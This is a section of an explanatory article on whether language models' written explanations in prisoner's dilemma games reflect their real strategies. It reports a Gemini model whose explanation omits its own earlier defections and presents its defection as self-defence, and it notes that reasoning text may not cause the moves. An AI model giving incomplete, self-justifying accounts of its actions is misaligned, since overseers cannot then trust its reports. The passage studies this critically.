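### Are the models' explanations evidence of their strategies?

Language models can also explain their moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros asked for an explanation before each move and collected almost 32,000. Two language models coded a random tenth of these explanations for whether they mentioned how long the game might last and whether they included a guess about the partner's strategy. The coders agreed substantially (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the reasoning influenced the models' decisions.

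One of their own examples shows why an explanation can be a poor guide to what happened. After three rounds against generous tit-for-tat, a Gemini model noted that its partner had cooperated once and defected twice. It then defected, partly because "the opponent seems likely to defect as well". This scripted partner opens with cooperation and defects only in the round after the other player defects. Gemini must have defected in the first two rounds, and the partner was retaliating. The explanation leaves this out, so someone who read it without the moves would think Gemini was defending itself against a hostile partner.

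Whether a model explains its move before or after making it also matters. Fontana and colleagues asked for the move first, so the written reason couldn't have influenced it. In the tournaments, the explanation came first and could have influenced the move, but even an explanation that fits the move may not have caused it.

The 2026 study of reasoning traces offers somewhat better evidence, because the model began to defect more once it had identified in its reasoning that its partner always cooperated. But the same internal process could have produced both the written conclusion and the defection. To test whether the text itself matters, an experimenter could replace the sentence that identifies the partner's strategy, leave the record of moves unchanged, and see whether the model still defects.
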